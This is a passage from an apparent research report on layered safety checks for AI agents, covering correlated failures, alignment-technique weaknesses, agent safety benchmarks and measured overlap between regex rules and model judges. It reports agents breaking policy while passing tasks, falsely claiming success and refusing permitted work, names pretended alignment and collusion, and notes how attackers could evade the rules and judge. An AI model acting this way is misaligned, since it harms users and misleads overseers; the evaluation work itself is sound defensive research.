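None of these three experiments can fully explain why the programs failed together. Their baselines assume that a given program is equally likely to fail on every test, so joint failures could exceed the prediction just because some inputs are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model implies. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same model shared more failures than programs from different models, which suggests that a common model adds to the overlap that hard inputs cause.

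### Antivirus engines

Antivirus engines are a closer comparison to safety evaluators than the launch programs are, because they also have to recognise something harmful rather than calculate an answer. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop and colleagues, 2011) analysed the verdicts of 32 engines on 1,599 malicious files that decoy computers had collected over 178 days. Combining engines and counting a file as detected if any one of them flagged it caught considerably more malware than relying on one engine. All the files were malicious, however, so the study couldn't show how many harmless files the combination would have blocked.

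Gashi and colleagues (2013) studied cases in which an engine detected a malicious file and later missed it. Because an engine's misses can change, an operator who measures how much two engines' misses overlap may have to repeat the measurement.

### Common causes and the beta factor

The formulas with θ assume that, on any given case, a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. A fault in something that both checks depend on breaks this assumption. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

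Safety engineers often allow for such events with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and disable all the redundant components at once. For two checks that each miss with probability p, a simple version of the calculation is

joint miss rate ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)².

The first term is the chance that both checks miss because of the common cause, and the second is the chance that they both miss by coincidence. With p at 10% and β at 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 0.81%, or about 1.8%. A third check reduces it to about 1.07%, and further checks only bring it closer to 1%, which *SAGE* calls the common-cause mass.

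The beta factor is convenient because it is a single figure, but it can mislead when the number of checks changes. A β of about 0.83 reproduces the 83 joint misses in the example where the same actions are hard for both checks. It also implies that five checks would still all miss about 83 actions, whereas the difficulty model gives 62, because each added check has some chance of catching a hard action. Eckhardt and Lee had already questioned whether a single correlation figure could describe failures whose overlap varies from input to input.

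### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* extends the question from checks on a finished system to techniques for making AI models safe in the first place. It compares seven techniques. Three of them train a model on feedback, which comes from people, from another AI model, or from a supervisor weaker than the model itself. The other four are:

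- **debate**, in which two models argue opposing sides before a human judge;
- **representation engineering**, which finds and alters patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty;
- **Scientist AI**, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals;
- **iterated amplification**, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger system on their combined work.

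For each technique, the paper considers seven conditions under which it might fail:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the cost of the technique, such as weaker performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
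- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training when it meets new situations.

The three feedback techniques share almost all their failure conditions. They are cheap to add to current models, but the paper lists all three as vulnerable to every condition except cost and, for human feedback, collusion. Combining them would therefore protect much less than their number suggests. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses in the paper's summary table, but they would cost the most.

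The paper also recommends research on combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a model that is only pretending to share human goals, which representation engineering could miss. Representation engineering avoids most of the conditions that threaten debate, but both methods remain vulnerable if safety training teaches the model dangerous lessons.

These judgements rest on arguments and earlier research. The paper reports no test of the techniques against a common set of failures, and it calls its analysis exploratory and uncertain. Some of its judgements also conflict. The summary table lists iterated amplification as safe from pretence and collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both, which would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four.

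Even a consistent table wouldn't give a joint failure rate. The paper counts something as a failure condition if it creates a "non-negligible chance" that a technique fails, so it doesn't distinguish a 5% chance from a 95% chance. It also doesn't estimate how likely each condition is. Two techniques with the same weakness might fail together almost every time, or only rarely, as the four launch programs that compared cosines did.

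## Recorded runs scored for task success, rule-following and safety

A run scored for both task success and safety can be a safe success, an unsafe success, a safe failure or an unsafe failure. An operator who relies on task scores should worry most about unsafe successes, because they count as passes. Few benchmarks report how often they occur. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks, of which 24 report safety alone, 12 report safety and task performance separately, 3 combine the two in one measure, and 1 measures how often agents refuse harmless work.

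An operator deciding how far to trust a passing score needs to know what share of successful runs were unsafe. Judging how well the task score would work as a safety check requires a different figure, the share of unsafe runs that passed. That figure resembles a miss rate, although nobody designed the task score to catch unsafe runs.

### Completing the task unsafely

*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents in four simulated settings: websites, an Android phone, planning of household chores, and control of a robot arm. The benchmark has 1,312 tasks. GPT-5 rewrote ordinary tasks so that each carried a risk, such as leaking confidential data. The users had no harmful intentions, and no attacker interfered. The benchmark used fixed rules and a GPT-5 judge to assess whether the agent had completed the task and whether its actions had caused harm.

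| Setting | Agent | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | GPT-5 | 10% | 15% | 15% | 60% | 61% |
| Websites | AWM | 11% | 14% | 19% | 56% | 56% |
| Phone | GPT-4 (1106 preview) | 19% | 8% | 60% | 13% | 28% |
| Phone | GPT-5 | 17% | 7% | 51% | 25% | 28% |
| Phone | AutoGLM | 1% | 1% | 41% | 57% | 50% |
| Household | GPT-5 | 25% | 41% | 6% | 29% | 62% |
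| Household | Qwen3-VL Instruct | 26% | 32% | 5% | 37% | 55% |
| Household | Qwen3-VL Thinking | 18% | 24% | 14% | 45% | 57% |
| Household | InternVL3.5 | 6% | 7% | 24% | 62% | 55% |
| Household | RoboBrain2.0 | 20% | 35% | 16% | 29% | 64% |
| Robot arm | OpenVLA | 30% | 20% | 29% | 22% | 40% |
| Robot arm | OpenVLA-OFT | 35% | 22% | 18% | 25% | 38% |
| Robot arm | π0.5 | 14% | 10% | 38% | 38% | 42% |

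The last column shows the share of successes that were unsafe. For OpenVLA's unsafe failures, the table uses 22%, which follows from the published safety rate, because the published figure of 51.67% would make the row add up to 130%.

GPT-5 completed 66% of the household tasks, more than any other agent in any setting, but 62% of those successes were unsafe. Across the 13 agents, between 28% and 64% of each agent's successes were unsafe. For 11 of the 13, failed runs were unsafe even more often than successful ones, so success was still some evidence of safety, though weak.

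A task score would have passed 59% of GPT-5's unsafe runs in the household setting but only 20% of its unsafe runs on websites, where it failed three quarters of the tasks. When an agent is bad at a task, the task score rejects many unsafe runs simply because they failed the task. Operators would lose some of this protection as agents improve, unless the additional successes were also safe.

Li, Lin and colleagues attribute the phone agents' fairly safe results in the table to poor performance, since the agents rarely got far enough to trigger the risk. GPT-5's results also need some caution because GPT-5 wrote the risky tasks and judged the runs.

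Even a safety check can miss harm if it examines only the end of a run. In the household setting, some safety conditions applied while the agent was working and others to the final state. Qwen3-VL Instruct met 74% of the final-state conditions but only 9% of those that applied while it was working.

*OSGuard* separates safety from ability more clearly. Its developers chose 40 desktop tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete, and made 45 riskier versions by adding hazards such as decoy files or protected settings. They kept the user's instruction unchanged and left a safe way to finish. The agent completed all 45 tasks but did 17 of them unsafely, so the original success test would have passed all 17 unsafe runs. The agent was least safe on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something by mistake.

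The developers then had another model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, review each action before it ran. This safety evaluator turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded safely. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In a separate test, the same evaluator had correctly judged 80% of 324 labelled actions, but only half of the 58 from the riskier tasks. The hazards that misled the agent were apparently hard for the evaluator too, as one would expect if some cases are difficult for most checks.

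### Violations on the way to a result

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to examine how agents reach their results. It has 210 tasks from eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Most of the analysis concerns teams of agents with different roles. The benchmark specifies which tools and records an agent in each role may use and what that agent may tell the others. The agents receive their goals and tools but don't see these specifications. During a run, the software logs every tool call, every record opened and every message. HarnessAudit then applies fixed rules to compare the log with the specifications.

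The researchers tested ten configurations, each pairing a model with the software that runs it. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had the highest task completion score, 0.82 out of 1, but a safety score of only 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, had the highest safety score, 0.77, with a completion score of 0.56. Configurations with higher completion scores tended to have lower safety scores. This may be partly because agents that get further with a task usually take more actions, and longer runs had more violations.

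HarnessAudit scores runs on a scale, so its results do not divide into the four groups. The nearest equivalent is the safety score when task completion was at least 80%, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.76 on a sample of tasks. The benchmark multiplies safety by a weighted average of completion, quality of actions and stability under disturbance, so an agent can't compensate for poor safety by finishing more tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest combined score, 0.41. The paper's text gives the highest score as 0.32, but its formula and component scores support 0.41.

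In all ten configurations, agents were worse at keeping to permitted records than to permitted tools. They usually picked a reasonable tool and applied it to the wrong record. The refund agent would make this mistake if it used its permitted order-lookup tool on another customer's order. A gate that checked only the tool's name would let that call through.

Safety scores were lower for teams of agents than for single agents. The score for tool use fell from 0.91 to 0.64, and the score for access to records fell from 0.85 to 0.63. When agents broke the rules on communication, they more often shared information they should have withheld than contacted an agent they weren't allowed to. Checking only the final answer can miss such leaks. Li, Fung and colleagues cite AgentLeak, a privacy benchmark with 1,000 scenarios, in which audits of final outputs missed 41.7% of violations.

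### When unsafe runs also fail

In *AeroCopilotBench*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found very few runs in which a model completed the task but broke a safety rule. They gave 12 models 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, such as restarting an engine in flight, and ran each task three times. The safety rules came from each aircraft's handbook, and a violation counted even if the model later corrected it.

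| Result | Runs | Share of all 2,628 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1,024 | 39.0% |
| Unsafe success | 20 | 0.8% |
| Safe failure | 1,308 | 49.8% |
| Unsafe failure | 276 | 10.5% |

A task score alone would have passed 20 of the 296 unsafe runs, or about 7%. In OSGuard it would have passed all 17.

Part of the difference comes from how success is defined. The cockpit benchmark requires the model to meet every goal in the procedure, including the final positions of the controls, so restarting the engine is not enough. Of the 1,604 runs that were not safe successes, 1,068 achieved all the critical goals but missed some other requirement. An outcome check that required only the critical goals would have passed more runs, perhaps including some unsafe ones.

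OSGuard uses tasks with deliberately added hazards that an agent could trigger while still completing the task. An operator therefore can't use its 38% figure as an estimate for ordinary work.

Safe failures are also hard to interpret, because an agent may avoid harm by being incompetent, by stopping sensibly or by refusing work it should do. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by creating four versions of the same task, varying whether it looks risky and whether the agent is allowed to do it. GPT-5.5 scored 99.5% for safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of permitted tasks that looked risky.

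Another pair of results suggests that lack of ability explains few of these failures. The standard version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the permitted, risky-looking tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%. The uncensored version's safety score on the forbidden tasks was lower, at 66.4% compared with 97.4%. A benchmark that reported only safety would rank the standard version higher without showing how much permitted work it left undone.

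### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

A buyer who sees that a model does well on one safety benchmark may expect it to do well on others. Li, Fung and colleagues tested this by running 12 models on four benchmarks:

- **AgentHarm** measures how fully agents carry out harmful requests. The researchers used 50 tasks.
- **AgentDojo** measures how often agents follow instructions that an attacker has planted in the data they read. The researchers used 50 cases from each of five simulated workplaces.
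- **InjecAgent** tests the same kind of attack. The researchers used 50 cases.
- **ODCV-Bench** measures how often agents break ethical, legal or safety constraints to reach a performance target. It has 40 scenarios, each in two versions.

The table gives the results for five of the models. Higher figures are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
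| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for the worst result on AgentDojo.

The researchers measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which equals 1 if every benchmark ranks the models identically and 0 if all the models end up with the same average rank. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. Four random rankings would give an average W of 0.25, so there is no sign of agreement beyond chance. No pair of benchmarks had a significant correlation after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest correlation, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench,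 was −0.53.

Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could barely rank them. The 100% results on AgentDojo also need checking, because the same three models scored zero on InjecAgent, which tests a similar attack. Li, Fung and colleagues consider the vulnerability real because four of AgentDojo's workplaces ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. But a set-up error that affected every workplace would produce the same pattern.

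The benchmarks also test for different dangers, so we would expect them to disagree if they provide coverage. Obeying a planted instruction and breaking the law to reach a sales target could easily have separate causes. The comparison therefore gives a buyer good reason not to rely on a single safety score. An operator can't use it to learn whether two checks would miss the same failure, because it ranks models and does not compare verdicts on individual runs.

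### Four checks on 456 telecom runs

Huang did compare verdicts on individual runs. The runs come from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, whose developers published 456 attempts at customer-service tasks for a phone company. There were 114 tasks with four attempts each. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. Huang applied four checks:

- The **outcome check** is the benchmark's own. It reads the final state and tests whether the agent took certain required actions.
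- The **rule checker** tests the full log against rules extracted from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide. People audited the 20 rules and repaired two. Huang's comparison leaves out a formatting rule that the agent broke in 452 runs.
- The **support check** makes two tests of whether the agent had grounds for what it did. If the agent says a fault is fixed, a healthy diagnostic must have followed its last change. If it sells extra data, it must have read that the customer's allowance had run out.
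- The **early-warning monitor** is a simple statistical model that reads a run as it unfolds and predicts whether it will fail. Huang trained it on the outcome check's verdicts and set its threshold to allow false alarms on at most 10% of the runs that passed.

| Check, in the order Huang added them | Runs flagged | New runs flagged | Running total | Runs flagged by no other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
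| Outcome check | 231 | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 160 | 391 | 95 |
| Support check | 117 | 10 | 401 | 5 |
| Early-warning monitor | 183 | 6 | 407 | 6 |

The numbers of new runs depend on the order of the checks, which Huang chose for illustration, but the last column doesn't. By that measure, the rule checker contributes by far the most, because the other three checks together flag only 312 runs.

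#### The restored line

In one run, the company has suspended a customer's line. At steps 9 and 10 the agent looks up the line and reads that its contract ended on 31 January 2025. The customer then pays an overdue bill. At step 28 the agent restores the line, although the policy forbids this once a record shows that the contract has ended. At step 37 it hands the customer over to a human colleague.

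The benchmark gives this run full marks because its outcome check required only the hand-over, which took place. The check did not require the line to stay suspended.

The situation arose in 32 runs. The agent broke the rule in 30 of them, and the outcome check passed 22 of those 30, which only the rule checker reported. Huang also replayed the 30 restorations through a gate that enforces the rule, and it blocked all of them. The gate adds nothing to the total of 407, because the rule checker had already flagged these runs. A replay also can't show what the agent would have tried after being blocked.

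#### What the other checks found

Huang gives an example of a failure that only the outcome check flags. The agent works for 49 steps, breaks no rule and never claims success, but doesn't fix the fault. One of the seven runs that only the outcome check flagged could be like this.

The agent sold another gigabyte of data for $2 to a customer who had used only 8.7 of 15 GB. This unnecessary top-up broke no rule, but the support check flagged it. The outcome check had already failed this run, so the support check identified a bad decision within a known failure.

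In 112 of the 117 runs that the support check flagged, the agent said the fault was fixed without a healthy diagnostic to support the claim. The outcome check passed 71 of the 117. The fault may well have been fixed in some of those 71, since an agent can be right without having checked.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses "false success" for runs in which the agent confidently reports success but the task has failed. An outcome check catches these runs but misses the opposite case, "corrupt success", in which the agent reaches the required result by breaking procedure, as it did with the restored line.

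The monitor's main advantage is speed. In a run with a picture-messaging fault that had six causes, it raised an alarm at step 4, when an operator could still have intervened. The agent worked for 107 steps and still failed.

### How the flags overlap

If two checks flagged runs independently, the expected number of shared flags would be the product of their flag totals divided by the number of runs, 456. For the monitor and the outcome check, that is 183 × 231 / 456, or about 93. The last column of the table gives the φ correlation calculated from the counts. It describes flags across all 456 runs because nobody has established which runs were real failures.

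| Pair of checks | Both flag | Expected if independent | Only the first flags | Only the second flags | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and support | 102 | 87 | 236 | 15 | 0.18 |
| Rules and monitor | 131 | 136 | 207 | 52 | −0.05 |
| Rules and outcome | 178 | 171 | 160 | 53 | 0.07 |
| Support and monitor | 30 | 47 | 87 | 153 | −0.17 |
| Support and outcome | 46 | 59 | 71 | 185 | −0.13 |
| Monitor and outcome | 161 | 93 | 22 | 70 | 0.61 |

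Five of the six pairs of checks are close to independent. The exception is the monitor and the outcome check, which share 161 flags instead of the 93 expected from independent checks, because the monitor was trained on the outcome check's verdicts. Huang counts checks that share labels as a single source, so by that standard an alarm from both is not confirmation from two sources, though an operator might take it that way.

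The monitor also missed the same violations as the outcome check, flagging none of the 30 runs with a forbidden restoration. When Huang retrained it on violations of the contract rule, it caught 22 of the 30, although 42 of its 64 alarms were for runs that hadn't broken the rule. In a second set of runs, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, a monitor trained on outcomes caught none of 22 forbidden restorations, while one trained on the contract rule caught 20. Changing the training labels made the difference, which suggests that an operator buying a second monitor should ask what its developers trained it on.

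The six runs that only the monitor flagged are weak evidence that it catches failures the other checks miss. Huang trained the monitor to predict failure on the outcome check, and all six runs passed that check, so the alarms are false by that standard. Some of the runs may contain real problems that no other check looks for, but nothing in the study shows this.

### How much the flags prove

A rising total of flagged runs doesn't by itself show that the checks find different failures. Four checks that flagged runs at random, at the same rates as Huang's four, would together flag about 430 of the 456 runs, more than the actual 407. The finding therefore depends on what the flags refer to.

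The rule checker found 540 violations, counting each broken rule once per run. Of these, 502 involved troubleshooting steps, such as checking the network mode or confirming that a SIM card works after reinserting it. Only 36 concerned the customer's bill, the price of extra data or the contract, and 30 of those were the forbidden restorations. Breaking a rule was only weakly linked to failing the task in these runs, although skipping a troubleshooting step can leave a fault unfixed. The outcome check failed 53% of the runs that broke a rule and 45% of those that broke none.

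Four of the rules also depend on information the agent never had. They apply only when a particular fault is present, and the rule checker gets that fact from the benchmark's hidden records. These four account for 307 of the 540 violations. An assessor may reasonably want to know that the agent overlooked the relevant setting, but overlooking a setting is different from reading that a contract has ended and restoring the line anyway.

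How often the task score seems to pass a bad run therefore depends on which rules count. Of the 225 runs that passed the outcome check, 160 (71%) broke at least one rule, but only 22 (10%) broke the contract rule.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scores τ-bench runs for skipped authorisation, invented confirmations and wrong statements about policy, as well as for task success. It found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In a manual analysis of 131 cases, 78% of Kimi's errors concerned following the policy or describing it accurately, while GPT-5's errors were spread more broadly.

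Huang's support check and monitor are simple stand-ins for more elaborate methods, so the counts are weak evidence of how well those methods would perform. A second program gave the same result as the rule checker on every rule in every run, which makes coding errors unlikely. But both programs use the same interpretation of the policy, so they would share any mistake in it. A model, rather than people, audited the support check's two tests.

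The 456 runs also provide less evidence than 456 independent runs would, because the four attempts at each task tend to have similar results. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message. If all the runs were independent, this would put the true violation rate below 0.66% with 95% confidence. Treating only the 114 tasks as independent raises that limit to 2.6%.

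Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and newer agents may restore fewer expired lines. The outcome check would then pass fewer forbidden restorations, but it would still give a full score to any agent that produced the same run. The newer models in HarnessAudit also broke rules while completing tasks, though the tasks were different.

The largest gap is that no independent audit has established which of the 456 runs contain real failures, so nobody can calculate a miss rate for any of the four checks or a joint miss rate for all four. The 49 runs that no check flagged may include failures that none of the checks was designed to detect. An auditor would learn most about the value of the extra checks from those 49 runs and the 95 that only the rule checker flagged.

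## Measured overlap in the errors of rules and model judges

Yang measured the joint miss rates that the telecom runs couldn't provide. The test used 1,119 proposed agent actions that were already labeled, including 560 that a gate should block. Yang gave all the actions to a layer of fixed rules and to four model judges, then recorded which harmful actions each layer let through.

### The actions and the layers

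The rule layer consists of 174 regular expressions, which are text patterns that software can search for. For example, one pattern might match commands that delete a whole directory. The rules come from AgentTrust, which Yang also built, to intercept agents' actions. Three of the judges are Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). Yang's records list the fourth as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

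The judges saw the proposed action, the tool and its parameters, but not the human-written description of each action. For 126 of the 560 harmful actions, the description contained a word that gave away the answer. In a separate test on 87 harmful actions, a judge from DeepSeek missed five without the descriptions and none with them.

The actions come from three collections.

| Collection | Actions | Harmful | How it relates to the rules | Harmful actions the rules miss |
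|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 300 | 129 | Yang tuned the rules on it | 6.2% |
| Independent | 630 | 344 | The AgentTrust team wrote it later, then added rules for threats the rules had missed | 6.1% |
| External | 189 | 87 | It covers areas such as cloud services, which the rules were not written for | 52.9% |

The rules therefore had an advantage on 473 of the 560 harmful actions. The external collection has a different weakness. A language model wrote its actions, and the project kept only those where a human annotator agreed with the original label. This makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline cases.

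### One judge with rules, or two judges

Judges could answer "review", which sends the action to a person. If we count a review as a catch, Haiku and Opus each miss 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%), and the rules miss 75 (13.4%).

| Pair | Both miss | Expected if independent | Opus's 59 misses that the other layer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 7 (1.3%) | 7.9 (1.4%) | 52 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 (5.2%) | 6.2 (1.1%) | 30 |

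The rules are less accurate than Haiku, but they catch far more of what Opus misses. Haiku still catches about half of Opus's misses, so adding a second model judge helps, but much less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

Yang expresses the difference as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". If n independent layers each had a miss rate of g, their joint miss rate would be gⁿ. Yang works backwards from the measured joint miss rate to find n:

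n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For the rules and Opus,

g = √(0.1339 × 0.1054) = 0.1188

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.1188) = 2.06.

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.1054 and

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 1.32.

The rules and Opus therefore do about as well as two independent layers, while the two judges do about as well as one and a third. The value for the rules and Opus is slightly above 2 because they shared 7 misses instead of the 7.9 expected from independent layers, a difference too small to mean anything.

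Even complete overlap doesn't always give a value of 1. Two layers can't share more misses than the better layer has, so the lowest possible value, which Yang calls the floor, is

floor = ln(lower of the two miss rates) / ln(g).

The floor is 1.06 for the rules and Opus, and 1.00 for Haiku and Opus. The floor rises when one layer is much worse than the other. On the external collection, where the rules miss more than half the harmful actions, the floor is between 1.54 and 1.73 for pairs that include the rules. A score of 1.75 for such a pair on that collection could indicate almost complete overlap.

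The next table gives all ten pairs, with floors in brackets.

| Pair | Both miss, if "review" is a catch | Equivalent layers | Both miss, if "review" is a miss | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 (1.36) | 10 | 1.88 (1.08) |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 (1.06) | 14 | 1.86 (1.01) |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 (1.06) | 7 | 2.09 (1.06) |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | 2.13 (1.06) | 14 | 2.03 (1.09) |
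| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 (1.00) | 35 | 1.32 (1.05) |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 1.28 (1.12) | 52 | 1.30 (1.09) |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 (1.12) | 53 | 1.22 (1.15) |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 1.40 (1.31) | 31 | 1.34 (1.07) |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 (1.31) | 27 | 1.34 (1.02) |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 5 | 1.57 (1.41) | 32 | 1.44 (1.17) |

Every pair that includes the rules scores higher than every pair of judges, whether reviews count as catches or as misses. The typical φ correlation is close to zero for the rule pairs. For the judge pairs, it is 0.34 when reviews count as catches and 0.43 when they count as misses. Some scores rest on very few joint misses, so their uncertainty ranges are wide, and some ranges for the rule pairs overlap with those for the judge pairs.

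Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for the Opus judge, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a log field recording which model had replied. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the external collection and 32% in the internal one, so comparing the Opus judge's results across the collections partly compares the two models.

Yang then repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude judges. Individual results changed a lot, with Sonnet 4.6 missing 21 harmful actions where Sonnet 5 had missed 95. But with reviews counted as misses, the rule pairs still scored 1.88 to 2.18 and the judge pairs 1.20 to 1.37. The gap between the two kinds of pair is therefore more credible than any single miss rate in the study.

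Layers that miss different actions can also raise different false alarms. On 246 harmless actions from the independent and external collections, the rules raised 17 false alarms, and each of the four judges wrongly flagged at most one of those same 17 actions. An operator who adds the rules to a judge therefore gets nearly all of the rules' false alarms on top of the judge's own.

### Why accuracy did not predict added coverage

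If reviews count as misses, the three Claude judges together let through 32 harmful actions. GPT-5.5 catches 13 of these, and the rules catch 28. Yet GPT-5.5 has the lower miss rate on its own, at 9.8% compared with 13.9% for the rules.

This is because a layer's overall miss rate depends on all 560 harmful actions, while its added coverage depends only on the 32 that the judges miss. A layer can catch many of the other 528 without adding any coverage.

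Yang found that an add-on set of rules for cloud services reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, which would look good in a product comparison. But it added no coverage to any three-judge stack, because the judges already caught the additional actions it blocked. On the external collection, for example, it blocked 15 more harmful actions, and all four judges had already caught every one of them.

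The add-on also lowered the number of equivalent layers for the rules and Haiku, from 2.03 to 1.81 on the external collection with reviews counted as catches. The pair let through the same two actions with or without the add-on, but the improved rules missed fewer actions overall, so those two made up a larger share of the rules' misses. An operator who chose rules by this score would therefore pick the weaker set. The score measures how much two layers' errors overlap, so an operator also has to count the harmful actions that get through.

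A simple blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions, but it caught two or three of those that each three-judge stack missed. The better cloud rules caught fewer of the judges' misses, and the main rule layer caught far more.

These examples show that accuracy can be a poor guide, but they don't provide a better formula. Yang tested only one add-on, and nearly all its effect was on one collection. A different set of cloud rules might catch actions that the judges miss.

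### When a request for human review counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, Haiku for 17, Sonnet for 12, the rules for 3 and Opus for 2. How these answers are counted therefore affects GPT-5.5 most, and Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the counting method.

| Conclusion | If "review" is a catch | If "review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, much the lowest | 9.8%, close to Opus |
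| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Harmful actions that GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57, above the Claude pairs | 1.34 to 1.44, only slightly above them |

Yang calls all five differences reversals, although some are better described as changes in size. Under the stricter count, for instance, GPT-5.5 still adds 13 actions to those the Claude judges catch. In all five, GPT-5.5 looks better when reviews count as catches.

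A judge that answered "review" to everything would miss nothing by the lenient count, but any protection would depend entirely on the people reading its queue. The lenient figures therefore show what a stack could achieve with perfect reviewers.

### A test of independence

In a small sample, φ can be near zero even when the failures of two layers are linked. Yang therefore set a stricter test of independence, using the odds ratio. This divides the odds that the rules miss an action when the judge also misses it by the odds when the judge catches it. A ratio of 1 means no link. A pair passed only if the whole 90% uncertainty range for its ratio lay between 0.5 and 2.

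| Pair | 90% range of the odds ratio, if "review" is a catch |
|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Rules and Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Rules and Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 |

All four pairs failed the test. Three of them would have failed even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. The range for GPT-5.5 is so wide because it shared only two misses with the rules.

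For Opus and Sonnet, the range fails only at its lower end, where the rules would tend to catch what the judge misses. An operator would welcome that. The upper end is what matters for safety, and it is below 2 for both pairs. However, this reading is more lenient than the test Yang planned, and it doesn't change the result for Haiku or GPT-5.5.

Yang also tried a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.30. All four rule pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges whose misses were clearly linked. Passing therefore doesn't establish independence. The study detected no link between the rules' misses and the judges', but it didn't rule one out.

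### Unfamiliar actions and other kinds of rule

The results are weaker where the rules don't fit the work. On the external collection, the rules would catch only about half of what a judge let through, even if their misses were independent of the judge's. With reviews counted as misses, rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges in all 12 comparisons on the independent collection, but came out ahead in only 1 of 12 on the external collection. Rules for file deletion are of little use to an operator whose agent manages cloud accounts, even if their errors are very different from a judge's.

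Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on risky shell code from RedCode-Exec, another team's dataset. If reviews count as misses, the rules and every judge missed more than half of the 558 snippets that all three judges assessed. The rules missed 431, and each judge missed between 336 and 407.

On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49 on this dataset, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. On the main data, the ranges were 0.86 to 1.10 for the rules and a judge, and 0.08 to 0.33 for two judges. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another, but they no longer looked independent. Much of the extra overlap seemed to come from snippets that were hard for every layer. The dataset contains only risky code, so it can't show how many false alarms the layers would raise.

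This outside test deserves more weight than its size suggests, because Yang built the rule system and the project supplied all three main collections. The test supports the ranking of the pairs but not the claim that rules and a judge amount to two full layers.

Text-matching rules are also only one kind of guarantee check. A regular expression determines exactly whether a pattern appears in a command, but harmful commands can be written in many ways. The refund shop's $500 limit reads a number and a permission check reads a credential, so neither depends on how a threat is worded. Yang didn't test either kind, but their misses might overlap less with a judge's than those of text-matching rules do, or the checks might simply cover a narrower set of failures.

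No one adapted the actions to get past the layers, either. Adaptive attackers have defeated published defences against both jailbreaks and planted instructions. Someone who knew the 174 patterns could write a harmful command that matches none of them, then try to get the model judge to allow it.

### Seven defences against jailbreaks

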